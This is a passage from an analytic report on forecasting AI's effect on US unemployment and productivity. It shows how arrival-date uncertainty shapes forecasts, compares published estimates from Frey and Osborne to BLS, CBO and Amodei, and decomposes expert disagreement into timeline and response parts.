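In 2032, about 2.2 million additional Americans are unemployed if the AI arrived in 2028, and none are otherwise. The average is about 650,000, which doesn't match any of the three futures. An unemployment insurance fund that set aside enough for 650,000 people would have less than a third of what it needed if the AI arrived in 2028, and would need none of that money otherwise.

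The average also misrepresents how unemployment changes over time. In the futures where AI arrives in 2028 or 2035, unemployment rises by 1.3 points for about five years and then recovers. The average never exceeds about half a point, but it is above zero for most of 2030 to 2043. With probability spread over more arrival dates, the average's two humps would merge into one long, low rise, much like a slow transition with a known start date. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that workers will have more than a decade to adjust, when the forecaster expects a five-year shock and doesn't know when it will begin.

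Replacing the probabilities with a single date doesn't help. The most likely date in the example is 2035, and the average date is 2036 or later. Using either date gives a forecast of zero for 2032, which leaves out the 30 percent chance of 1.3 points. Publishing that chance alongside the average forecast would be more informative.

When crowding lengthens job searches, the forecaster should also calculate unemployment for each arrival date before averaging. With Levy Yeyati's limit on capacity, arrival in 2028 leads to 1.7 points of extra unemployment in 2032, which makes the average across arrival dates 0.5 points. Averaging displacement first would give a flow of 0.6 percent of the labor force a year and only 0.4 points of extra unemployment, because a flow that small causes little crowding.

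For a given calendar year, a small change in the arrival date can affect the forecast more than a large change in the speed of re-employment. Moving the AI's arrival from 2028 to 2030 reduces the 1.3-point effect in 2032 to zero, while shortening the job search from eight months to three reduces it to 0.5 points.

### The general form

For any year t, the forecast is

average extra unemployment in year t = sum over arrival dates T of P(T) × g(t − T)

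P(T) is the probability that the capability arrives at T, and g is the *response*, meaning extra unemployment as a function of the years since arrival. With an adoption lag of L years before displacement begins, the response in the example is

- zero until year L;
- (s × τ / D) × (1 − e^(−(x − L)/τ)) in year x, from year L to year L + D;
- its level at year L + D times e^(−(x − L − D)/τ) after that.

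If adoption follows a smooth S-curve and D is the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent, the peak rate of displacement is only about 10 percent higher than s / D.

Because P and g are separate, a forecaster can update P on news about AI progress and g on news about the labor market. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that over five years, experts' forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work moved substantially from mid-century toward the near term. A forecaster who responded by raising the chance of arrival in 2028 from 30 to 50 percent would increase the 2032 average from 0.4 to 0.6 points without changing any assumption about workers or employers.

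### When the formula breaks down

The general form applies the same response to every arrival date, but adoption may be faster if AI arrives later. If AI arrived in 2035 and displacement started after one year and lasted three years, extra unemployment would peak at 2.2 points instead of 1.3. Growth in the capacity to retrain and place workers would reduce unemployment. If that capacity grew by 5 percent a year, it would be about 40 percent larger in 2035 than in 2028. Forecasters can account for these differences by writing a separate response for each arrival date, but this requires more assumptions.

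A single arrival date also poorly describes AI that keeps improving. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI's reach grows toward all cognitive work, so displacement has no natural stopping point. If displacement continued at 2 percent of the labor force a year, extra unemployment would stay at 1.3 percentage points instead of fading after five years. Some people would also lose the jobs they had moved into. If AI took a quarter of those jobs, and a quarter of each later set of replacement jobs, the number of job searches would eventually rise by a third.

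Models of improving AI produce very different long-run employment results. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) models AI that learns from workers and can then displace them. The model implies a 23 percent loss of employment, half of it within five years. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues) simulates twenty years of progress in which adoption costs fall by 90 percent and exposure to AI rises ninefold. Long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 percent in this simulation because workers retrain and their labor strongly complements AI. Readers can't use the simple formula to choose between these results, because it assumes that every displaced worker eventually finds a job.

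Policy reactions would also change the response. Interest rate cuts would shorten searches, probably most in the futures with the most displacement, so a fixed τ could overstate the worst cases. Restrictions on AI would lengthen D. A forecaster can state that the forecast assumes no new policy or give a second response that includes a policy reaction.

Finally, displaced workers may stop looking for work. If a share x of them leave the labor force instead of finding a job, and they are equally likely to give up at any point in the search, extra unemployment approaches

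(s × τ / D) × (1 − x)

where τ is how long the search would take on average if nobody gave up.

In Levy Yeyati's model, the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good depends on the speed of adoption. He compares two transitions with the same total displacement. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent in the slower transition and 4.4 years in the faster one. At his reference capacity, 8 percent of displaced workers leave for good in the slower transition and 26 percent in the faster one. With half that capacity, the figures are 24 and 45 percent. Longer queues and lower pay in the jobs that are hiring make retirement or disability benefits more attractive than continuing to search.

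If AI displaced 10 percent of the labor force over two years and job searches took eight months, extra unemployment would approach 3.1 percentage points if 8 percent of displaced workers left the labor force, and 2.5 points if 26 percent left. The unemployment rate would be lower in the second case, but 2.6 percent of the labor force would have left permanently, compared with 0.8 percent in the first.

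## Timeline assumptions left unstated in published studies

Few published forecasts separate the arrival date of AI capabilities from the economy's response. Most give a single number. To compare two of them, a reader has to find out which AI capabilities each forecaster assumed, what period each forecast covers, how fast the forecasters expected employers to adopt AI, and what each number measures.

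In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published the best-known estimate, that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. In 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Tyna Eloundou and co-authors estimated how many work tasks language models could speed up. The same year, Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points, and the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that half of today's work activities could be automated at some point between 2030 and 2060. In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published an estimate of AI's effect on productivity, and the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published one ten times as large.

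In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) and the Congressional Budget Office's economic forecast, updated in January (CBO 2026), also allow for some effect of AI.

| Forecast | AI capability assumed | Date or period | Adoption | What it measures |
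|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | Machine learning and robots, still weak at creative and social work | "Perhaps a decade or two" | Left out | Share of jobs that machines could do |
| Eloundou and co-authors (2023) | Language models of early 2023, with or without added software | None | Left out | Share of tasks that AI could speed up |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Tasks up to the middle of a difficulty scale | Ten years after widespread adoption begins | Faster and slower cases | Productivity growth, share of workers replaced |
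| McKinsey (2023) | A forecast for each of 18 human capabilities | 2030 to 2060 | Early and late scenarios | Share of work activities automated |
| Acemoglu (2024) | Roughly the AI of 2023 | Ten years | 23% of exposed tasks | Productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | AI that reaches three times as many tasks | Ten years | 50% of exposed tasks | Productivity |
| Amodei (2025) | Not stated in the warning | One to five years | Not stated | Entry-level jobs, unemployment |
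| BLS | Not stated | 2025 to 2035 | Conservative adjustments | Jobs by occupation and industry |
| CBO | Not stated | 2026 to 2036 | Gradual | Growth, unemployment, participation |

### Frey and Osborne's "decade or two"

Together with machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne judged, for each of 70 occupations, whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks if enough data were available. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using nine O*NET ratings of abilities they thought hard to automate, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Their 47 percent figure is the share of employment in occupations with a probability above 70 percent.

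Frey and Osborne expected this potential for automation to develop over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and didn't estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. News coverage often dropped both qualifications. US employment grew by 13 percent between 2014 and 2024, according to BLS's *Employment Projections* (2025). Frey and Osborne didn't forecast mass job loss within a decade, so this growth doesn't refute them, and the upper end of their range runs until 2033.

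The order in which they expected machines to gain abilities has held up less well. Their model gave restaurant cooks a 96 percent probability of being automatable, and writers and application software developers about 4 percent each. By late 2026, the best AI agents could do software tasks that take a person about a week. Robots still struggled to fold laundry and wash dishes, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). A retraining program guided by the 2013 scores would have trained cooks for software jobs, which were more exposed to AI by 2026 than the scores implied. Karger and colleagues still describe the study as the standard baseline for classifying which occupations computers could automate, so its assumptions may survive in newer work.

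### Exposure to the AI of 2023

Eloundou and co-authors had people and GPT-4 rate O*NET tasks. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. Models alone could do this for about 15 percent of tasks, and for 47 to 56 percent if developers also built software around them. About 19 percent of workers had jobs in which at least half the tasks were exposed. The 47 percent here is unrelated to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, which counts jobs that machines could do entirely.

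The study gives no timeline because the researchers declined to predict when models would improve or when employers would adopt them. Its capability condition appears in the instructions to the raters, who had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words of text and had no information about the past year unless someone supplied it. The same tasks would get higher ratings today because AI agents in 2026 can read all the files in a large project, look up current information and carry out a long series of steps.

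These ratings still shape official statistics. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorts 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. It combines three sets of ratings of what AI could do, including those by Eloundou and co-authors, with two sets of data on what people use AI for. BLS warns that the ratings assume AI from mid-2023 or earlier, and that a category is not a forecast of job losses.

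The usage data are newer, but one of the two sets still depends on the 2023 ratings. It counts work that people do with Anthropic's Claude only if the raters judged that a language model could speed up the task. It therefore omits any 2025 use of Claude for tasks that the raters thought a language model could not speed up.

BLS also converts each score into a rank among occupations. If AI became able to do twice as much in every occupation, neither the ranks nor the categories would change. They can help a student compare accounting with nursing, but they can't show how far AI has advanced since 2023.

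### Adoption ranges from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

Goldman Sachs stated its capability assumption more clearly than most. Its economists assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on O*NET's seven-point scale of difficulty. Broadly, they expected AI to replace workers in jobs where such tasks made up at least half the work, and to assist workers in jobs where they made up less. On that basis, AI would replace about 7 percent of US workers and assist 63 percent. They also varied how capable AI became, how many workers it displaced and how fast firms adopted it, which gave a range of 0.3 to 3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

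The study's central estimate of 1.5 points applies to the ten years after widespread adoption begins, but the study doesn't specify when that is. A reader who considers adoption widespread once a quarter of firms use AI would start counting around the end of 2026. Someone who wants to see firms reorganize their work first might start in 2032. AI Frontiers plots the estimate alongside other forecasts from 2026 to 2035, which ties it to calendar years that the study didn't specify.

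McKinsey forecast when technology would match people in each of 18 capabilities, such as understanding language. It then added time for developers to build products, for costs to fall below wages and for employers to adopt them. Machines do half of today's work activities by 2030 in the early scenario and by 2060 in the late one. The midpoint, 2045, was about a decade earlier than in McKinsey's previous estimate, mainly because generative AI had brought forward the dates for several capabilities.

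The scenarios vary capability and adoption together, so a reader who expects fast AI progress but slow adoption by employers can't tell which date applies. Separate ranges for capability and adoption would take little extra space.

### One productivity formula with two results

Acemoglu and the team of Aghion and Bunel estimated AI's effect on *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output relative to the combined amount of labor and capital that produces it. As the comparison in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows, they used the same formula:

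TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate × average cost saving × labor share

The labor share is the part of the value produced that goes to workers, adjusted for exposure to AI. Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8 percent. The next table also shows what Acemoglu's result would be if he changed only one input to Aghion and Bunel's value.

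| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with only this input changed | What the input concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% | AI capability |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% | Both |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% | Both |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% | Economics |

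Because the formula multiplies its inputs, logarithms can divide the tenfold gap among them. Exposure accounts for 47 percent of the gap and the labor share for 3 percent. The other half comes from whether automating a task is profitable and how much it saves, both of which mix capability with economics. Profitability depends on what the AI costs and how often it fails, but also on wages and firm size. An insurer with 2,000 clerks can spread the cost of setup over far more claims than a broker with three. The cost saving depends on how good the AI's work is and how much the employer spends checking it.

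Much of the disagreement about exposure between Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel concerns how much developers could build on an existing model. The sources of their inputs suggest that Aghion and Bunel do not expect better AI to arrive sooner than Acemoglu does. Acemoglu took his exposure figure from the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors, his figure for profitable tasks from a study of computer vision, and his cost saving from experiments with early chatbots. According to Karger and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel used the same exposure ratings but counted what GPT-4 could do with extra software built around it. Neither estimate specifies when a more capable model will arrive.

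Applying these inputs to a ten-year period assumes a timeline. Acemoglu's result is a forecast for 2034 only if the AI that affects the economy until then is about as capable as the AI of 2023. He also argued that AI would have most trouble with "hard" tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, where the right action depends on context and the result is difficult to check. That argument is weaker now because models handle many workplace tasks, but it still has some force because METR found that they do worse on work that is difficult to score.

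MIT Stone Center also puts Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios into this framework. Over the six years to 2030, TFP rises by 0.7 percent in the modest scenario, 3.1 percent in the substantial one and 13.4 percent in the extreme one. The modest scenario's inputs are nearly the same as Acemoglu's, with a cost saving of about 26 percent.

The studies differ mainly in their dates. Multiplying Acemoglu's first two inputs gives the share of the economy's work that AI does after ten years, which is about 4.6 percent in 2034. Interpolating and extending Korinek and colleagues' curves gives the year AI would reach that share in each of their scenarios.

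| Forecast | When AI does about 4.6% of all work |
|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Mid-2027 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Spring 2028 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Mid-2030 |
| Acemoglu | 2034 |

Acemoglu's estimate therefore resembles the modest scenario with a delay of about four years. None of these productivity figures is an employment forecast, since a firm can use a gain to produce more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer people.

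### Three assumptions behind the growth forecasts

Forecasts of AI's contribution to economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. In May 2026, AI Frontiers charted several of them and calculated that the gap between the lowest and highest would reach nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. It attributed the spread to three assumptions.

One unstated assumption is about which tasks AI can do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks from hard ones and expects little progress on the hard ones, while Korinek treats difficulty as continuous and expects AI to handle progressively harder tasks. Another is about how much regulation, liability and the effort of installing new systems will slow adoption. AI might read medical images better than most radiologists and still need approval from regulators, insurers and medical boards. The third is about whether AI can automate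 research. If it can, the number of researchers would depend on the supply of computers instead of people, and growth could keep accelerating. Otherwise, AI may raise output once and leave the long-run growth rate about the same.

In the terms used here, Korinek's position treats hard tasks as a question of when AI will be able to do them. Regulation affects the adoption lag. Automated research would bring forward the arrival dates of other capabilities and also raise growth directly. A jobs forecast needs at least one more assumption that most growth forecasts can leave out, about how quickly displaced workers find new work.

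Some of the spread comes from comparing figures that measure different things. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent and an 18 percent growth rate in one of Korinek's scenarios. (The formula above gives 0.71 instead of 0.66 when the labor share is 57 percent.) But Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's covers one, so the difference in yearly rates is about 250-fold. The rates differ because they assume different AI capabilities. Acemoglu's estimate is for AI like that of 2023, while Karger and colleagues describe Korinek's scenario as an economy in which AI can already do most jobs better than most workers. Acemoglu could accept Korinek's result for such an economy without changing his own estimate.

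The contrast over adoption is smaller than it appears. AI Frontiers compares Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year with just over 0.5 in models from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Karger and colleagues cite a later OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries with high exposure to AI. That range is for output per worker, which tends to give a higher figure than TFP because it also rises when firms buy more equipment.

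AI Frontiers proposes tests that could settle each question. It argues that if copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses, teachers and tradespeople hold up, Acemoglu is right that AI automates only easy tasks. But wages might follow this pattern even if AI can also do difficult tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks, including many difficult ones, yet electricians' pay rises steeply while office workers' pay falls. Directly measuring what AI can do, as Mertens and colleagues and METR do, would better test a claim about capability.

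The analysis concludes that the evidence favored the skeptics as of May 2026. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI had small, mixed effects on the labor market and a small effect on productivity, and that most firms used it lightly or not at all. But all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios start from AI doing 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026, so small effects at that point fit the extreme scenario as well as the modest one.

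### Official projections

BLS projects that US employment will grow 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, partly because of AI. That is the largest job loss of any major occupational group. BLS also expects AI to create work. The industry that includes data centers and web hosting will gain 120,400 jobs, and the number of data scientists will grow by about a third.

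The projection has a clear end date but no stated assumption about AI capability. According to BLS slides, staff used the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors to choose which occupations to study, then selected cautious adjustments. The agency generally adjusts for a new technology only when there is convincing evidence of a long-term change. This rule works for a technology that spreads over decades, because evidence builds up early, but it works less well for AI if the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every few months. Convincing evidence from employment data could then arrive years after the capability.

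The projected decline in office jobs is also slow enough to happen without layoffs. A 4 percent decline over ten years is about 0.4 percent a year, far less than the around 7 percent of cognitive workers who quit each year in Korinek and colleagues' model.

CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, and expects the adoption of generative AI to contribute to growth. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, report that CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. That sector is about three quarters of the economy, so the contribution to the whole economy is roughly 0.075 points a year, almost the same as Acemoglu's 0.07. CBO has not published a figure for later decades.

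A median forecast can hide what the forecaster expects in less likely cases. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. With a probability that low, the median would barely change whether rapid progress eliminated one million jobs or twenty million.

CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) shows unemployment falling from 4.6 percent in 2026 to 4.2 percent in 2032. Labor force participation declines from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, which CBO attributes to changes in the makeup of the population. That explanation implies no net effect of AI on participation.

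Participation has already fallen that far, since the employment figures for November 2026 imply a rate of about 61.8 percent. This early fall may have nothing to do with AI, but a forecaster who measured AI's effect in 2030 as the gap below CBO's path would count it as part of that effect.

Dynan and colleagues add four scenarios for the next thirty years to CBO's projections. Two of the scenarios include job losses. In the milder one, unemployment ends up 1 percentage point higher and participation 1 point lower than they otherwise would be. In the more severe one, unemployment rises by 2 points and participation falls by 4, leaving about 6 percent fewer people in work. The economists thought it too difficult to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

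Their scenarios specify economic consequences but not AI capabilities. A 4-percentage-point fall in labor force participation could come from moderately capable AI if the workers it displaces rarely find new work, or from very capable AI if they usually do. A budget official therefore couldn't tell from news about AI progress alone which scenario was becoming more likely. The fall is close in size to the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2050 in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists.

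### Two forecasts rewritten with their conditions

The BLS projection and Amodei's warning seem to describe different countries. Rewriting each as a conditional forecast shows how much of the conflict comes from what they leave unsaid. The BLS projection for office work could read as follows:

If AI changes staffing between 2025 and 2035 only as much as BLS considered well supported by August 2026, the United States will have 4.0 percent fewer office and administrative support jobs in 2035 than in 2025.

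This wording keeps the BLS figure and includes the agency's caution in the condition. It also makes clear that BLS publishes no figure for a future in which AI changes staffing much more than the condition assumes.

Amodei's warning needs more additions:

If, by the end of 2027, US businesses can buy AI that does at least 95 percent of junior office workers' tasks as well as they do and for half the cost, and employers use it for at least half of that work by the end of 2029, the US unemployment rate will reach at least 10 percent in some month before June 2030.

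Only the unemployment figure and the final date come from Amodei's warning. The 2027 date is an inference from Anthropic's March 2025 statement to the US government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. The thresholds for performance, cost and adoption are invented, and Amodei might choose others. He said only that AI "could" have this effect, so a full forecast would also need a probability.

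The rewritten version leaves out the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, which deserves its own forecast. That loss could happen through reduced hiring alone, even with unemployment well below 10 percent.

The simple formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much displacement would raise unemployment from 4 percent to 10 percent. If displaced workers take eight months to find new jobs, AI would have to displace about 9 percent of the labor force each year, or 15 million people. If crowding lengthens the average search to 18 months, 4 percent a year would be enough, or about 7 million people. Reaching 20 percent unemployment would take 24 percent a year with eight-month searches and about 11 percent with 18-month searches.

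Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, near the bottom of the range Amodei warned about. His company has therefore published a set of assumptions under which the lower part of his warning would come true.

### Which conflicts remain

The BLS projection and Amodei's warning no longer contradict each other once their conditions are written out. A reader could accept both, then judge how likely each condition is, which is mostly a question about AI progress and adoption.

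Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk of automation doesn't conflict with BLS's projected job growth, because they estimated what machines could do, while BLS projects how many people will have jobs. Acemoglu's small productivity gain and Korinek's 18 percent growth don't conflict either, because they assume very different AI.

Acemoglu still disagrees with Aghion and Bunel after this exercise, even though they used the same formula for the same length of time and started from ratings of similar language models. Data on how many exposed tasks firms find worth automating, and on how much they save by doing so, could narrow the gap even if nobody changes their forecast of when better AI will arrive.

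Amodei and the typical economist also seem to disagree about how much unemployment would rise in response to more capable AI. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 6 percent, even if AI could by then outperform every paralegal, clerical worker and customer service agent. Amodei's range starts at 10 percent. Timing could explain part of the gap. AI that reached this level in December 2030 would have had little time to displace anyone, while Amodei's warning implies that it arrives years earlier.

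Another part comes from the choice of measure. The same economists' median forecasts for rapid progress, 59.3 percent participation and 6 percent unemployment, imply that about 55.7 percent of adults would have jobs. If participation had stayed at the 61.5 percent they expected with slow progress, because the additional people who left the labor force were still looking for work, unemployment would be 9.4 percent at the same level of employment. The economists' forecast is therefore close to the bottom of Amodei's range if both include these people as unemployed. The upper part of his range would still require many more people to lose their jobs, or to search much longer for new ones, than the typical economist expects by 2030 even from very capable AI.

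## How much of the disagreement is about timelines

Stating the conditions behind two forecasts can show that they are compatible, but it doesn't show how much experts disagree about when AI capabilities will arrive and how much they disagree about the effects. Measuring this requires asking the same person how likely each level of AI capability is and what they expect at each level. Karger and colleagues asked for both, and their results indicate that forecasters do not mainly disagree about when capable AI will arrive.

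### The argument that the disagreement is about AI

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) gives the clearest statement of that view, according to Karger and colleagues. Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, compared published forecasts of how much AI would add to growth and concluded that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics". Forecasters seemed to differ mostly over how fast capabilities would improve, and less over how much AI affects the economy today, how quickly it will spread, and how well AI services can replace human ones.

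Acemoglu and Korinek share much of their theory but apply it to very different kinds of AI, so their dispute over growth partly fits this account, as Karger and colleagues accept.

But published forecasts are weak evidence about the economics. Nobody can tell from Acemoglu's estimate what he would expect from AI that could do most jobs. If he and Korinek disagreed about that too, readers couldn't tell from the published numbers.

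The forecasts are also mostly about growth. Cunningham later added columns for employment and labor's share of income to his table, and many of the entries are "not discussed". Two economists could agree about everything that affects growth and still have different, unpublished views on how long a laid-off clerk takes to find work.

### Splitting the gap between two forecasters

When two people have given both probabilities and conditional forecasts, simple arithmetic divides the gap between their unconditional forecasts into two parts:

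timeline part = sum over scenarios of (difference in probability × average of the two conditional forecasts)

response part = sum over scenarios of (difference in conditional forecast × average of the two probabilities)

If the forecasts are means, the two parts add up to the whole gap. Demographers have used the same method since the 1950s, for example to measure how much of the difference between two countries' death rates comes from one having an older population.

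Ana and Ben are two of the invented forecasters from the first section. Ana gives the AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and Ben gives it 10 percent. Both expect unemployment of 9 percent if it arrives by then and 4.5 percent if it doesn't. The timeline part of their gap is (0.3 − 0.1) × 9 + (0.7 − 0.9) × 4.5 = 0.9 percentage points. The response part is zero because their conditional forecasts are identical.

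Carla agrees with Ana that the AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving, but she expects unemployment of 6 percent if it does, while Ana expects 9 percent. The timeline part of the gap between their forecasts is therefore zero, and the response part is (9 − 6) × 0.3 = 0.9 percentage points.

| Pair | Gap | Timeline part | Response part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana minus Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ana minus Carla | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
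| Carla minus Ben | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Carla and Ben publish the same number because their two disagreements cancel out. Carla's higher probability changes the forecast by 0.9 points if we apply Ben's conditional forecasts and by 0.3 if we apply her own. Neither choice is more correct, so the formula uses the average, 0.6.

Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which two forecasters of economic growth disagree about both timelines and the response to AI. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent with it and 2 percent without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. Their unconditional forecasts are therefore 4.4 and 2.76 percent. The timeline part accounts for 1.44 points of the 1.64-point gap and the response part for 0.2, so these two forecasters would fit Cunningham's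 description.

### From two forecasters to a whole group

Sixty economists form 1,770 pairs, so Karger and colleagues instead divided up the *variance* of the group's forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation.

They first fitted a probability distribution to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once for the unconditional forecast and once for the rapid scenario. Lacking these percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, the researchers merged the two and worked out what each person must believe about them. The mean follows from the averaging rule:

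mean without rapid progress = (unconditional mean − P × mean with rapid progress) / (1 − P)

where P is the person's probability of rapid progress. Ana's numbers would give (5.85 − 0.3 × 9) / 0.7 = 4.5. A similar equation gives the variance, but for some respondents the result was negative, which is impossible, and the researchers dropped those forecasts.

They then pooled everyone's distributions. It is as if someone drew a scenario at random using the group's probabilities, then drew a forecaster, giving more weight to those who think that scenario likely, and finally drew an outcome from that forecaster's distribution. The outcomes vary for four reasons. Each forecaster is unsure what would happen in a given scenario and unsure which scenario will occur. Forecasters also disagree with one another on both points, and with two scenarios these disagreements are

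response disagreement = sum over scenarios of (group's probability × variance across forecasters of their conditional means)

timeline disagreement = variance across forecasters of P × (group's mean with rapid progress − group's mean without it)²

For forecasters A and B, disagreement about timelines accounts for 11 percent of the total variance, and disagreement about how employment responds to AI accounts for 3 percent. The method can therefore detect a dispute that is mostly about timelines. The remaining 86 percent comes from A's and B's own uncertainty.

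The real economists look very different:

| Economists' forecasts | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Own uncertainty about which scenario | Response disagreement | Timeline disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 3.5% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 81.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 73.7% | 0.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% |

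Most of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, not from disagreement among them. For participation in 2030, that uncertainty accounts for about 88 percent of the variance, and response disagreement accounts for nearly all of the rest.

Other groups show the same pattern. For participation in 2050, response disagreement accounts for 61.7 percent of the variance among AI experts, 40.9 percent among the general public and 25.4 percent among superforecasters. Timeline disagreement accounts for 0.7 percent of the variance among AI experts and less in the other groups.

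Variance exaggerates the contrast because it squares every difference. In percentage points of participation, the economists' response disagreement in 2050 has a standard deviation of about 4.2, compared with 0.3 for timeline disagreement. Response disagreement is therefore about 14 times as large by standard deviation, although the ratio between the percentages in the table is 200.

### Why the timeline share is so small

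How much timelines contribute to the disagreement depends on how much economists' probabilities of rapid progress differ and how much they think rapid progress would matter. Their probabilities are fairly close together, and half of them are between 6.7 and 20 percent. The figures above imply that the group's mean forecast for participation in 2050 is only about 3.7 percentage points lower with rapid progress than without it. Someone who raised their probability from 6.7 to 20 percent would therefore lower their forecast by about half a point.

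Timeline disagreement accounts for little of the variance more because rapid progress has a small effect on the forecasts than because the economists give it similar probabilities. Suppose they disagreed about timelines as much as possible, with 14 percent certain of rapid progress and the rest certain it wouldn't happen. If their conditional forecasts stayed the same, timeline disagreement would still rise to only 3.7 percent of the variance for 2050. With their actual probabilities, timeline disagreement would match response disagreement only if forecast participation were about 50 points lower with rapid progress, which would leave roughly one adult in ten in the labor force.

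Economists expect a much smaller effect largely because they expect slow adoption. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist thought generative AI would assist with only 24.2 percent of work hours in 2030, versus 8 percent in the slow scenario. When economists explained in writing why they expected modest growth, they most often mentioned that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, some also pointed out that power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build.

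The researchers suspect that the survey's charts of past data pulled forecasts toward historical values. If so, that would also shrink the timeline term, which falls to a quarter of its size when the expected effect of rapid progress is halved.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides more of the disagreement about timelines. Economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was, and the middle half gave it a probability between 16.8 and 60 percent. If one economist thinks slow progress is likely and another thinks moderate progress is likely, their forecasts for the merged scenario will differ, and the method counts that difference as response disagreement.

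A rough calculation across the three scenarios can separate disagreement about timelines from disagreement about what would happen in each scenario. Suppose one economist has a slow timeline (60 percent slow, 33.3 percent moderate, 6.7 percent rapid) and another has a fast one (16.8, 63.2 and 20 percent). If both use the group's median forecasts for participation in 2050 (59.2, 57 and 55 percent), their unconditional forecasts differ by 1.2 percentage points. If two economists instead share the group's average probabilities, but one holds the upper-quartile forecast in every scenario and the other holds the lower-quartile forecast, their unconditional forecasts differ by 5.3 points.

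By this measure, timelines contribute a little under a fifth of the combined 6.5 points. The comparison is crude, since few people are at the same quartile for everything. It still suggests that economists disagree several times more about the response than about timelines, but that timelines matter more than the 0.2 percent figure implies.

The researchers dropped forecasts that implied a negative variance, which may also have affected the results. A negative variance tends to appear when someone gives rapid progress a high probability but has a narrow unconditional range, so the researchers may have removed more people with fast timelines than with slow ones. They dropped 8 percent of economists' forecasts for participation in 2050 and 24 percent of AI experts' forecasts.

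### Disagreement about AI inside the scenarios

The scenarios describe AI only as of the end of 2030, but half of the forecasts are for 2050. Suppose two economists both assume rapid progress up to 2030. One expects AI to stall after that, and the other expects robots to do nearly all physical work by 2040. They will give very different participation forecasts for 2050, and the decomposition will count this as a disagreement about economics.

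The share of the disagreement that comes from different timelines is unknown. Respondents' disagreement about labor force participation does grow quickly, from a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points in 2030 to 4.2 in 2050, but some of that growth must come from other sources, such as different views about retirement and immigration.

Karger and colleagues also report how much of the response disagreement comes from each scenario. In 2050, rapid progress accounts for only 7.4 of the 39.7 percent, and the merged slow and moderate scenario for the other 32.2. That is partly because the merged scenario is far more likely. But even allowing for this, economists disagree nearly as much without rapid progress as with it:

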